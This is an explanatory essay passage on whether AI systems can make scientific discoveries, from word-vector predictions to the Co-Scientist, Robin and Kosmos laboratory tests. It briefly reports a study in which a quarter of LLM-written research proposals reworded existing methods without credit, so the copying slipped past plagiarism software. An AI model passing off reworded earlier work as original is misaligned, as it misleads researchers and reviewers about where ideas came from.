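The largest improvement was for COVID-19. Of the drugs and vaccines chosen from research published before 2020, 42 per cent had entered a clinical trial by July 2021, compared with 12 per cent of those chosen from text alone. About 7 per cent of all drugs in the pool had entered a trial by early August, so the text-only method did little better than chance. The ratios Sourati and Evans report are between 3.5 and 3.8, an increase of at most 280 per cent, though they describe the improvement as up to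 400 per cent.

Even when the walks ignored authors and moved only between materials, the predictions clearly beat the original word vectors, so part of the gain did not come from author data. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in the abstracts had misled Word2vec. To better isolate the contribution of author data, they trained a different kind of neural network with and without it. Adding author data raised the share of correct predictions from 48 to 62 per cent for thermoelectrics, from 50 to 58 per cent for ferroelectrics, and from 58 to 74 per cent for solar-cell materials.

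The model also ranked researchers by how likely they were to make discoveries in thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials. Of the top 50, 40 per cent published such a discovery the following year.

### Avoiding what people would find anyway

A system that can predict who will make a discovery next year may be predicting discoveries that those people would soon make without it. In Sourati and Evans's data, the more researchers who knew about both a material and a property, the sooner someone usually reported the connection. One of their successful COVID-19 predictions was the hormone progesterone. The researchers who began trials of it had reached the idea by a similar route, from the lower death rate among women and the hormone's effect on inflammation. Sourati and Evans warn that scientists could use such a system as a "scoop-machine" to beat others to their next result.

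They built a second version to look for ideas that scientists would probably miss. It scores each candidate on plausibility, using word vectors, and on its distance from the property, counted in steps through the network of papers and authors. A setting between −1 and 1 controls how the two scores combine. At 0, only plausibility counts, and at −1 or 1, only distance does. Positive values favour candidates far from the people studying the property, and negative values favour those nearby.

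As Sourati and Evans raised the setting, fewer of the predictions appeared in later papers, and those that did generally took longer to appear. For COVID-19, no prediction made with a setting above 0.4 entered a trial during the study. Sourati and Evans could not use later papers to judge whether the neglected ideas were good, so they scored them with theoretical models. On average, these scores stayed high until the setting reached about 0.4, and the best balance between promising and unexpected ideas was usually at 0.2 to 0.3. Some groups of predictions scored better than scientists' actual discoveries.

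The evidence is too weak to support Sourati and Evans's conclusion that ideas in this range are very likely to succeed. For thermoelectrics, they relied on calculated power factors, and such calculations had agreed poorly with laboratory measurements in the 2019 study. For diseases, they measured how close a drug's protein targets were to proteins involved in the disease. Closeness is a reason to test a drug, but it is weak evidence that patients would recover. They reported no laboratory tests of the neglected ideas.

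### What a time-sliced test can show

The 2019 test is good evidence that old abstracts contain information about which compounds researchers will study next, because each model was trained only on earlier papers.

But these tests measured whether researchers later studied a prediction, not whether it was right. In the materials tests, a prediction counted as correct when the compound first appeared in an abstract with a word for the property. An abstract reporting that the compound was a poor thermoelectric would have counted too. In the COVID-19 test, a drug counted once it entered a trial, even if the trial later showed that it had no effect.

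Scoring predictions by whether they later appear in print counts good but untested ideas as failures. Suppose one program proposes ten compounds that laboratories are already planning to study, and six appear in print within five years. A second program proposes ten compounds that would all work, but nobody else has considered them and none appears in print. The first program scores 60 per cent and the second scores zero, although the second would be far more useful to a laboratory willing to try its suggestions.

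The test also can't show how much time a program would have saved. Anubhav Jain, who led the Berkeley team, said that some materials could conceivably have been discovered years earlier. For that to happen with CuGaTe2, somebody in 2009 would have had to take the list seriously, make the compound and measure it, without knowing which of the 50 suggestions would succeed. Publishing a prediction before running the experiment, as happened with baricitinib, is a stronger test of whether the idea works, but it makes it harder to tell whether people would have had the idea anyway, because the published proposal helped to prompt the studies.

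Time-slicing was easy with word vectors because researchers could train a new model on abstracts published before any date they chose. It is much harder with the large language models that replaced these systems, whose training data may include papers published after the chosen date.

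## Why language models seemed to discover nothing, 2023 to 2026

During training, a large language model takes in far more of the scientific literature than any person could read. In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a scientist why, given this, no model had made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He said that a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and realise that there was a cure. Swanson used similar reasoning to link fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome.

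The economist Tyler Cowen joked that year that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". He was less sure in *Dwarkesh’s Question*, a later post on his blog Marginal Revolution, where he also passed on Patel's report that nobody had given a good answer.

### Had they really found nothing?

In early 2025, Cole Wyeth made a stronger claim on LessWrong, a forum where AI researchers often argue about the future of their field. He wrote that language models had never done anything important, that they had proved no theorem anyone cared about, and that they had made "precisely zero" new connections in any area of science.

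Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, asked the forum for counterexamples and offered one he had heard second-hand. A chemist could not get one step of a synthesis to work. A language model explained what was probably going wrong and suggested a different set-up. This fixed the problem, and the chemist could not find the idea anywhere online. Demski did not identify the chemist, compound or model, so nobody can check the story.

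Most of the replies had similar weaknesses. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz had said that an OpenAI model gave him a striking new idea for cancer treatment, but he was an enthusiastic early tester of the company's models, and nobody in the discussion knew whether the idea worked. A Google system had proposed an explanation for drug-resistant bacteria that matched a research team's unpublished finding, but one commenter found that the researchers had given the system a related paper they had written. Three mathematicians credited models with suggesting a conjecture and finding an elegant proof of it, but the mathematicians had already proved it themselves.

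The best counterexample was FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023. A language model wrote millions of short programs, and a second program scored them and passed the best ones back to the model to improve. A few of the programs built a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, which was larger than any such set known before and which anyone can check. One commenter objected that the language model was only one part of a larger search, but that is an argument about who deserves the credit. Wyeth's "zero" was therefore slightly too low when he wrote it.

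Another commenter thought people were dividing credit badly between humans and models. A mathematician may think of five half-formed ideas, reject four, and find something useful while failing to make the fifth work. If a model supplies the five ideas and a person rejects four, observers tend to credit the person with the whole insight. They will then see no machine insights until a model can do every step, and the change will look sudden.

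Demski also had a reason to expect that models could combine what they had read. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training example named it. As Demski admitted, the researchers already knew the answer, so the experiment shows that a model can recombine facts but not that it will find anything people don't know.

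### Explanations for the shortage

The essayist Gwern Branwen attributed the apparent lack of discoveries to two differences between models and human researchers. First, a model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from its own thinking. He compared this to a form of amnesia and knew of nobody with that condition who had produced a major new idea. Second, models do nothing between tasks, while a person's mind keeps working as she walks or sleeps and sometimes connects ideas she had never considered together.

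*LLM Daydreaming* proposes a program that would imitate this. It draws two random items from a store of facts and asks a model for a connection that isn't obvious, such as a shared problem or a contradiction. A second prompt asks a model to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds the best results to the store, so later draws can combine them with other items. According to the essay, pairs should be enough, because a useful combination of three ideas can form in two steps.

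Branwen guessed from the human example that this background search might take up to 20 times as much computing as the work users ask for. Few customers would pay for that much computing to get an occasional insight. He suggested that companies might run such systems themselves and use the results to train cheaper models.

The proposal depends on how well the critic judges ideas. Branwen assumed that judging an idea is easier than having one. But he also wrote that "almost all combinations are useless", and when good ideas are so rare, a fairly good critic will still pass many more bad ideas than good ones. Suppose a program examines 100,000 pairs, and ten are worth pursuing. If the critic passes all ten and only 2 per cent of the rest, researchers receive about 2,010 proposals, of which about one in 200 is good.

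That rarity alone could answer Patel, whose well-read person might notice thousands of shared symptoms without finding a cure. Wren's network had the same problem in 2004, when it ranked fish oil more than a thousand places down its list for Raynaud's. People remember the connection Swanson noticed because it turned out to be worth a trial.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, blamed what developers reward. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025) reports his argument that developers were building "overly compliant helpers" that fill gaps between known facts, while a breakthrough needs someone who doubts what everyone believes and asks an unexpected question. This might explain why no model has overturned a theory. It doesn't answer Patel, because Swanson's discovery also filled a gap between known facts, which Wolf said the models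 were good at.

Another explanation is that models learn mostly from what people have written and much less from whether it turned out to be true. If so, they would pick up the literature's habits and blind spots along with its facts. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025) found some signs of this in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*. They wrote 1,125 questions based on real research tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The best models of 2025 scored 60 to 75 per cent, depending on the field, although GPT-5 scored 86 per cent on a widely used set of general science questions.

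Models from four competing companies tended to do well and badly on the same tasks. All four gave the same wrong answers to four of 22 questions about making porous materials. Song and colleagues think similar training data is a plausible cause, though the questions might also mislead anyone. Either way, a researcher gains little by asking a second model to check the first.

### Asking for ideas, then trying them

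Cowen's explanation is the easiest to test. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked a model for a large number of ideas and compared them with ideas from 49 researchers. All the ideas concerned prompting, or better ways to word instructions to a language model. Each researcher had ten days to write one proposal and was paid $300, with a chance of a $1,000 bonus.

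The machine ideas came from an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of seven topics, it collected up to 120 papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. A model then rewrote every proposal, human and machine, in the same style so that style would not reveal the source. The 79 reviewers, some of whom had also written proposals, did not know which proposals came from the machine.

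On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the machine ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference remained whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The machine ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that gap could have been due to chance.

The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 per cent of their past ideas. The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance. When half of them picked out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

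Two other results count against the daydreaming proposal. Only about 200 of every 4,000 ideas the agent wrote were distinct, even though its instructions listed the earlier titles and told it not to repeat them. Random pairs of facts might produce more variety. The critic is a harder problem, because the best automatic judge agreed with the reviewers only 53 per cent of the time. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also cites work that found that paper reviews written by language models focus less on novelty than experts' reviews do.

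In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 researchers to test whether the ideas worked by carrying them out. The team gave each researcher a human or machine idea at random, without saying which it was. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

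| Average score, 1–10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the machine ideas fell far more than scores for the human ones on every measure. The machine ideas also finished with lower scores, but with 24 machine ideas and 19 human ones, that final gap could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the machine ideas, and leaves open whether the human ideas were better.

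The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before the experiments, they often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. They had also praised some machine proposals for ambitious plans that were too expensive to carry out. Six called for people to judge the results, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

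People spent an average of 94 hours on each machine idea and 113 on each human idea, so a difference in effort may explain a little of the drop. Reviewers rated code quality the same in both groups, which makes this explanation less likely. The results cover only one 2024 model and one narrow kind of research, and later models may do better. Even so, testing 43 ideas took about 4,400 hours of skilled work in a field where experiments need only a computer.

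Some of the models' seemingly new ideas may also have come from earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for earlier work that resembled each one. The experts judged that 24 per cent either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without acknowledging it. Plagiarism software missed the copying because the models had reworded the ideas.

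Ordinary reviewers score novelty mostly by whether they remember something similar, so a reworded obscure paper can pass as original. But researchers also repeat forgotten work without knowing it. Only the same search on human proposals would show whether models repeat earlier work more often than researchers do.

### Comparing ideas with papers that came later

Carrying out every idea is too slow for large tests, so in 2026 several teams returned to the time-sliced test and checked machine output against later papers.

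The simplest version gives a model the ideas to combine. For each of about 17,000 papers, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, had a model pick two earlier papers whose ideas the paper had combined. They then gave other models summaries of these two "parent" papers and asked them to predict the later paper's main insight. Another model scored each prediction from 1 to 10 on how closely it matched the actual insight.

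Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, meaning it usually got the topic right but missed the actual contribution. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did about as well. Training Qwen3-4B to copy the correct answers helped only slightly. When the team instead rewarded predictions that came close to the real insight, it beat Gemini 3 Pro by 34 per cent.

The large improvement from a different kind of training supports the view that the usual training is part of the problem. But the new training still rewarded resemblance to what people wrote rather than correctness. A system trained this way gets better at predicting what researchers will write, like the "scoop-machine" that worried Sourati and Evans.

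The test papers came out after July 2023, when the extra training data ended. But all the models were released after that date, so their original training data may have included some of the test papers. If so, the large models' low scores are even less impressive. The test also leaves out the unusual step in Swanson's work, which was connecting research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's. Someone who is given a summary of each has little of the discovery left to make.

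In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) left more of the search to the machine. For each of 50 topics in machine learning, their program summarised up to 48 older papers, then read new ones in six batches, each covering two months. After every batch, it updated its notes and wrote roughly three hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as a hit if another company's model rated it as much the same as a later paper in problem and method, and similar in expected result.

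About 5.8 per cent of the hypotheses were hits, compared with 3.0 per cent when a model read all the papers at once. The program had at least one hit on 36 of the 50 topics, compared with 15 for the simpler method. It cost about $3 a topic. On average, the hits came 404 days before the matching papers. The team reports 55 hits in one place and 64 in another, so the exact rate is uncertain.

One hit proposed combining several recent techniques for training models from human feedback, and a paper published 15 months later combined similar ones. The proposal recombined four papers, but the same specialists would have read all of them, and in a field that publishes as much as machine learning, somebody was likely to try the combination. Tao and colleagues warn that using the program uncritically could encourage researchers to crowd into popular areas.

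Another version of the program, which tracked changes in the literature more closely, produced more original hypotheses but had a hit rate of only 1.4 per cent. Its hypotheses did better when they extended a conclusion reached by several papers than when they started from a contradiction between papers. Wolf would expect this from a machine that fills in blanks, but there were only 12 hits in total, so the pattern may not hold with more data.

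Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, came closer to measuring whether the ideas were true. Their system, Theorizer, produced 2,856 short theories about AI, most containing one or two general laws. In half the runs, the model worked from memory, and in the rest it first extracted evidence from up to 100 papers. The team also asked for accurate laws in some runs and novel ones in others. They turned each law into specific predictions and searched papers from the second half of 2025 for experiments that tested them:

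support rate = papers that support a prediction ÷ papers that support or contradict it

If three papers support a prediction and one contradicts it, the rate is 0.75. The team averaged these rates over all the predictions that at least one paper had tested.

| What the team asked for | Source of the laws | Support rate | Laws tested by at least one later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Memory | 88% | 45% |
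| Accuracy | Papers | 90% | 51% |
| Novelty | Memory | 34% | 4% |
| Novelty | Papers | 61% | 16% |

The accurate laws mostly described effects that the papers had already reported. In a sample of 100 laws written from papers, only 36 described a new effect, compared with 90 of the 100 novel laws. Journals publish more successes than failures, which may also have raised the support rates.

The novel laws were wrong more often. The model estimated that 76 per cent of the predictions from its novel, paper-based laws would hold, but 61 per cent did. That figure covers only the 121 laws that someone had tested. The other 669 were untested, so they may include good ideas as well as nonsense.

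The support rate of the model's novel laws nearly doubled when it read papers instead of working from memory. This casts doubt on the assumption in Patel's question that a model that had memorised the literature could use it like a person who had. A model trained on a paper may still be far from able to reason with it. The papers also included a year of research from after the model's training, which may account for some of the improvement.

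### What has changed since mid-2025

Wyeth's claim has held up worst. In the LessWrong discussion, he agreed that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had invented the conjecture for the purpose. A later comment lists four mathematical results from language models, including contributions to Erdős's problems, and says it is getting harder to tell whether models have discovered anything. Some of these results clearly meet his test, even if few mathematicians were waiting for the answers. Laboratories have since confirmed some hypotheses from AI systems as well.

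These results weaken the claim that models must learn continuously or daydream before they can find anything new. The models that answered Erdős's questions had fixed weights and worked on problems people gave them. Background search might still help find connections that nobody knows to ask about.

The Erdős results also make Cowen's joke look better than it did in 2024. When Si and colleagues asked an agent for good ideas in general, its ideas were repetitive and less good than they first appeared. Aletheia, working on Erdős's specific questions, found a few answers that seem to be new. Mathematicians had spent decades writing down precise questions worth answering, and a model could start from those. Patel had imagined a machine that would also find the question, and the Erdős results don't show that one exists. For the same reason, they do little to answer Wolf's complaint.

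The explanation based on training data has held up fairly well. Developers can train models on mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check, and many of the clearest successes have been in mathematics. But checking a proof is also much quicker than testing whether a drug works, so discoveries in mathematics would be confirmed first even if models were equally good at mathematics and drug discovery.

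Nothing since mid-2025 has weakened the idea that most unnoticed connections are worthless. Most of Aletheia's answers were flawed too, but mathematicians could reject the flawed ones by reading them, whereas nobody has yet run the experiments needed to test most of Theorizer's novel laws.

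## Machine hypotheses tested in the laboratory, 2025 to 2026

A language model can write thousands of hypotheses in the time a biologist needs to test one. Research groups that began testing machine hypotheses in the laboratory in 2025 therefore had to choose a handful. Google's Co-Scientist, the best-known system, does much of this selection itself.

### A tournament of hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0 model. The paper first circulated in February 2025, and *Nature* published it on 19 May 2026, according to Clinical Laboratory International (2026). The results below come from the *Nature* version.

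A scientist types in a research goal and any constraints, such as the equipment her laboratory has. One agent searches the web for relevant papers and writes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists. Another reviews each hypothesis as a journal referee would, looking for errors and for papers that already contain the idea. Other agents remove duplicates, rewrite the best hypotheses by combining or simplifying them, and look for recurring criticisms so that the next round can avoid them.

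The hypotheses also compete in pairs. For each match, a model simulates a debate about which of the two is better and names a winner. The system then updates their Elo ratings, a method borrowed from chess. The standard chess formula gives the share of matches that A should win against B:

expected share for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 per cent of the time. With a common chess setting, the stronger hypothesis gains 8 points for a win, while the weaker one gains 24. A good idea can therefore climb quickly, and the system can rank a long list without comparing every pair.

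Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses kept rising the longer it ran. But the ratings reflect only a language model's preferences, and Gottweis and colleagues caution that they aren't based on any independent ground truth. The best automatic judge that Si and colleagues tried in 2024 agreed with human reviewers barely more often than expected by chance.

Gottweis and colleagues also asked biomedical experts to compare Co-Scientist with three general language models on 11 problems the experts had set. The experts ranked the four systems from 1 to 4, and Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. The lead was small, since a system on par with the others would average 2.5. The experts rated Co-Scientist's proposals 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say these tests were too small for reliable conclusions.

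Co-Scientist can also misjudge whether an idea is new, because it relies on open-access papers and may miss earlier work behind a paywall. It has access to few negative results too, so it may propose something that a laboratory has already tried without success.

### Drugs for leukaemia

The first laboratory test was of existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and the team gave the 30 it ranked highest to cancer specialists. The specialists chose five, based on how each might affect processes involved in relapse and resistance to treatment. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced the survival of leukaemia cells grown in dishes, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate had little or no effect.

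Three successes in five tests are little evidence about the other 25 candidates, which the team did not test, and the specialists deserve some of the credit for those successes. The successful ideas were also not entirely new. Gottweis and colleagues describe the three drugs as candidates that already had supporting evidence.

Binimetinib, a treatment for melanoma, was the most potent. Concentrations as low as 2 nanomoles per litre halved growth in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. An earlier trial had found little benefit in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, however, Co-Scientist selected frail patients who had already had many treatments, because binimetinib is less likely than some other drugs to interact badly with common antifungal medicines. That may be a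 good reason to prefer it to those drugs, but it doesn't explain why binimetinib would work in patients much like those in the earlier trial.

The team then set Co-Scientist the harder task of proposing, without help from experts, drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, even in the laboratory. Experts picked three of its proposals for testing, and one, a compound called KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table shows how much KIRA6 it took to halve the growth of each type of cell.

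| Cell line | Type | Concentration needed (nanomoles per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Not leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and TK6, which suggests a dose could kill some leukaemia cells and spare healthy ones. But two of the four leukaemia lines needed five to ten times as much KIRA6 as TK6 did. In a patient with that kind of leukaemia, the drug might harm healthy cells first. The gap could still be useful if doctors can tell in advance which patients have cells like KG-1a.

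KIRA6 blocks a protein called IRE1α, which other researchers had already studied in this leukaemia. Co-Scientist found that work and rated its own idea as only moderately novel. That rating seems about right, since the proposal only combined a known target with a drug known to block it.

The team also tested seven drug combinations on two of the cell lines. Five combinations had a greater effect in MOLM-13 cells than the drugs' separate effects would predict, three did in KG-1a cells, and only two did in both.

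### Liver scarring and a comparison with an expert

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Co-Scientist suggested targeting three kinds of protein that control which genes are active, and suggested drugs that act on them. Peltz's laboratory tested the drugs on organoids, tiny clumps of human liver cells grown to behave somewhat like the organ. Two of the three reduced scarring without poisoning the cells. One was vorinostat, which American regulators had already approved for a cancer.

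Unlike the leukaemia work, this test included a comparison with a person's choices. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Peltz chose two drugs himself because they featured prominently in papers on liver fibrosis, and that neither helped.

Two of the system's three drugs worked and neither of Peltz's two did, but five drugs are too few to settle whether the system chooses better than an expert. If exactly two of the five drugs work, a random split into a group of three and a group of two would put both working drugs in the group of three 30 per cent of the time. Peltz also picked drugs that were prominent in the field, and an expert asked for less obvious ideas might have done better. Still, an expert's choices are a useful standard for a system meant to help experts, and other laboratories could repeat this comparison with more drugs.

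### An answer that the researchers already had

In the third test, Co-Scientist had to explain something that researchers had already worked out but not yet published. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance. One family, called cf-PICIs, turns up in many species, and the team wanted to know how it had spread so widely.

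These pieces of DNA travel in particles like those of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. The "cf" stands for "capsid-forming", because the pieces carry instructions for their own shells. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that these pieces of DNA can use tails from many kinds of phage, and so enter many kinds of bacteria. The Imperial group had already reached the same conclusion through experiments.

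How impressive this result is depends on how much of the answer the system had already read. The group had given it a 2023 paper of their own, which reported that these pieces of DNA make their own shells but take their tails from phages. The system still had to propose that the tails come from many different phages. The question hinted at this by asking how the DNA had reached so many species.

Co-Scientist made an inference that was not in the 2023 paper and ranked that inference above its other ideas. The system is unlikely to have copied the experimental answer, which was unpublished. But the researchers chose a question they knew had an answer and supplied a paper containing half of that answer, neither of which a scientist starting work on an open problem can do.

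### Robin and dry macular degeneration

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built a system that also analyses the results of experiments and uses them to choose the next ones. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 alongside the Co-Scientist paper, but the details here come from the May 2025 preprint.

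The team's motive was close to Swanson's. They point out that by 2010 researchers had described how the cancer drug dabrafenib works, but discovered only ten years later, by screening many drugs, that it can protect hearing. The protection follows from the same mechanism, so in principle a reader could have predicted it. Such connections are easier to recognise afterwards, though, when a reader no longer has to pick them out from thousands that lead nowhere.

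The team gave Robin only the name of the disease. It read 151 papers, listed ten possible causes of the damage, and proposed a laboratory test for each. A language model compared these proposals in pairs. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina that swallows worn-out material from the light-sensing cells. In macular degeneration these cells swallow less, so Robin suggested looking for drugs that make them swallow more. It then read about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs and compounds.

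Researchers then chose the top five candidates and ran the test on a human cell line. Robin had proposed feeding the cells fragments of real light-sensing cells, but the team used beads that glow once a cell has swallowed and begun to digest them, because these were easier to get. One of the five candidates, Y-27632, made the cells swallow more beads. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton.

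Robin analysed the results and proposed a second experiment to see which genes Y-27632 switched on. The drug tripled the activity of one gene, *ABCA1*, which makes a pump that removes fats from cells. Robin also proposed more drugs, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

Robin's idea drew more on earlier work than the phrase "novel treatment" in the paper's abstract suggests. Researchers had already proposed ROCK blockers for wet macular degeneration, a different form of the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's choice of Y-27632 to a paper it had read, which showed that the drug helped human retinal cells that were poor at engulfing material. Other papers had reported that retinal cells engulf material poorly in patients with macular degeneration. Robin connected these findings, as Swanson had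 connected fish oil to Raynaud's through blood viscosity. As far as Ghareeb and colleagues know, nobody had previously suggested ROCK blockers for the dry form on these grounds.

The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Robin's analysis found that treated cells swallowed 7.5 times as much as untreated ones, while a person who analysed the same data found 1.75 times as much. The machine that measures the glow records thousands of cells, and an analyst has to decide which signals come from single, living cells. Ghareeb and colleagues note that people make these choices differently, and that Robin's own results can vary between runs. Robin can repeat an analysis ten times and look for agreement, but all ten runs may share the same mistake. Both analyses found an increase, so the result supports the idea that ripasudil helps these cells swallow.

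### From a dish of cells to a patient

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in the two *Nature* papers as largely straightforward claims that a given drug will work for a given disease. Other programs had been generating such hypotheses for years, including the knowledge graph that led to baricitinib. In their main text, Gottweis and colleagues compare Co-Scientist with general language models and experts' guesses, but not with programs built to find new uses for drugs.

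That omission makes the leukaemia result hard to interpret. Many drugs harm cells in a dish at some concentration, so some of the specialists' choices might have worked no matter who drew up the list. If one in three of the drugs a specialist would find plausible slows the growth of these cells, a random choice of five would include at least three successes about one time in five. A fairer test would give a laboratory the top five drugs from Co-Scientist, five from an older program and five from a specialist working alone, without saying where each drug came from.

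The published successes also come from a larger set of attempts. Ghareeb and colleagues had Robin propose treatments for ten other diseases, but they report laboratory results only for macular degeneration. Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals and present laboratory tests in three areas. They reasonably explain that testing hypotheses on a large scale is too slow and expensive. They also report several failures, including the two leukaemia drugs that had no effect. But nobody can calculate how often these systems are right without a record of every hypothesis tested, including the unpublished ones.

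Even a complete record of cell tests would not show whether the drugs work in patients. Binimetinib is potent against leukaemia cells in a dish but did little in patients who had relapsed. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that a drug that works in cells may fail in a living body, where not enough of the drug may reach the cancer or it may damage other organs. Scannell had identified the same weakness in drug research generally. None of the leukaemia, liver or eye results comes from a trial in patients.

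### Kosmos and the accuracy of its conclusions

Co-Scientist's proposals need new experiments, but much existing data has never been thoroughly analyzed. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for finding patterns in such data. Edison Scientific, a company that includes many of the researchers who built Robin, developed the system.

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal. For up to 12 hours, Kosmos runs agents that read papers and analyse the data. It stores summaries of their findings in a shared record, which it uses to decide what to do next. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. At the end, it writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it.

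To check Kosmos's accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Scientists tried to confirm each statement through their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had relied on. They judged 79.4 per cent of the statements to be accurate. Mitchener and colleagues give only percentages for the three types of statement, but the counts can be worked out because only one set of whole numbers fits all the percentages.

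| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least reliable when it combined what it had read with what it had calculated, which is where a new idea is most likely to appear. The check covered only 19 such statements, so their true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. It measured accuracy, not importance, so a correct but obvious statement counted as much as a surprising one. A scientist would still have to check every interpretation, though Kosmos's links to papers and code should make this faster.

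Mitchener and colleagues describe seven discoveries. They classify three as reproducing findings that people had already made, two as adding support to existing findings, one as a new method of analysis, and one as a new finding about how neurons age.

One of the three reproductions used measurements from mice whose brains scientists had cooled to protect them from injury. Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones, as the researchers had concluded in work that was then unpublished. Its estimates for the 15 substances that changed most were almost identical to theirs, but since both used the same data, this mainly shows that Kosmos did the calculations correctly. The measurements didn't justify ruling out new production, because they recorded how much of each substance was present, not how fast the brain was making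 it.

The team also estimated how much human work a run replaces. They assumed that an expert would need 15 minutes to read each of 1,500 papers and two hours for each of 166 analyses, which comes to about 707 hours, or 4.1 months. But an expert who knows the field would skip most of the papers. Scientists who had worked with Kosmos estimated on average that its findings would have taken them about six months, but that average comes from only seven estimates, by people who had chosen to collaborate on the project.

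### A month in a robot laboratory

Co-Scientist, Robin and Kosmos all start from a problem that a person has chosen. In October 2026, Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one tried to let a machine make more of that choice by combining Google's model Gemini 4 Argon with Maria, Molecule.one's system for running a robotic laboratory. *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 based on a TechCrunch report, describes the month that followed in detail.

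The researchers asked for a valuable new kind of reaction that would run entirely in a single container. Three days later, the system proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks would join directly, carbon to carbon. Many drugs contain structures of this type, and chemists have long wanted easy ways to change single atoms in a molecule's core.

On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, and human chemists adjusted the plan. The robots started two days later, and the results were ready six days after that. Almost none of the experiments had worked. The chemists examined the products and found that two starting ingredients, used in nearly all the experiments, reacted badly with each other, which neither the chemists nor the machine had predicted.

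One of the 384 experiments succeeded, because it happened not to use that pair. The chemists ran follow-up tests by hand and then asked the system to replace the troublesome ingredient and vary the conditions. In the next round, 37 of 96 attempts worked, and in the last round six of seven did. By 1 November, the team had found that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting compounds, and they published a preprint.

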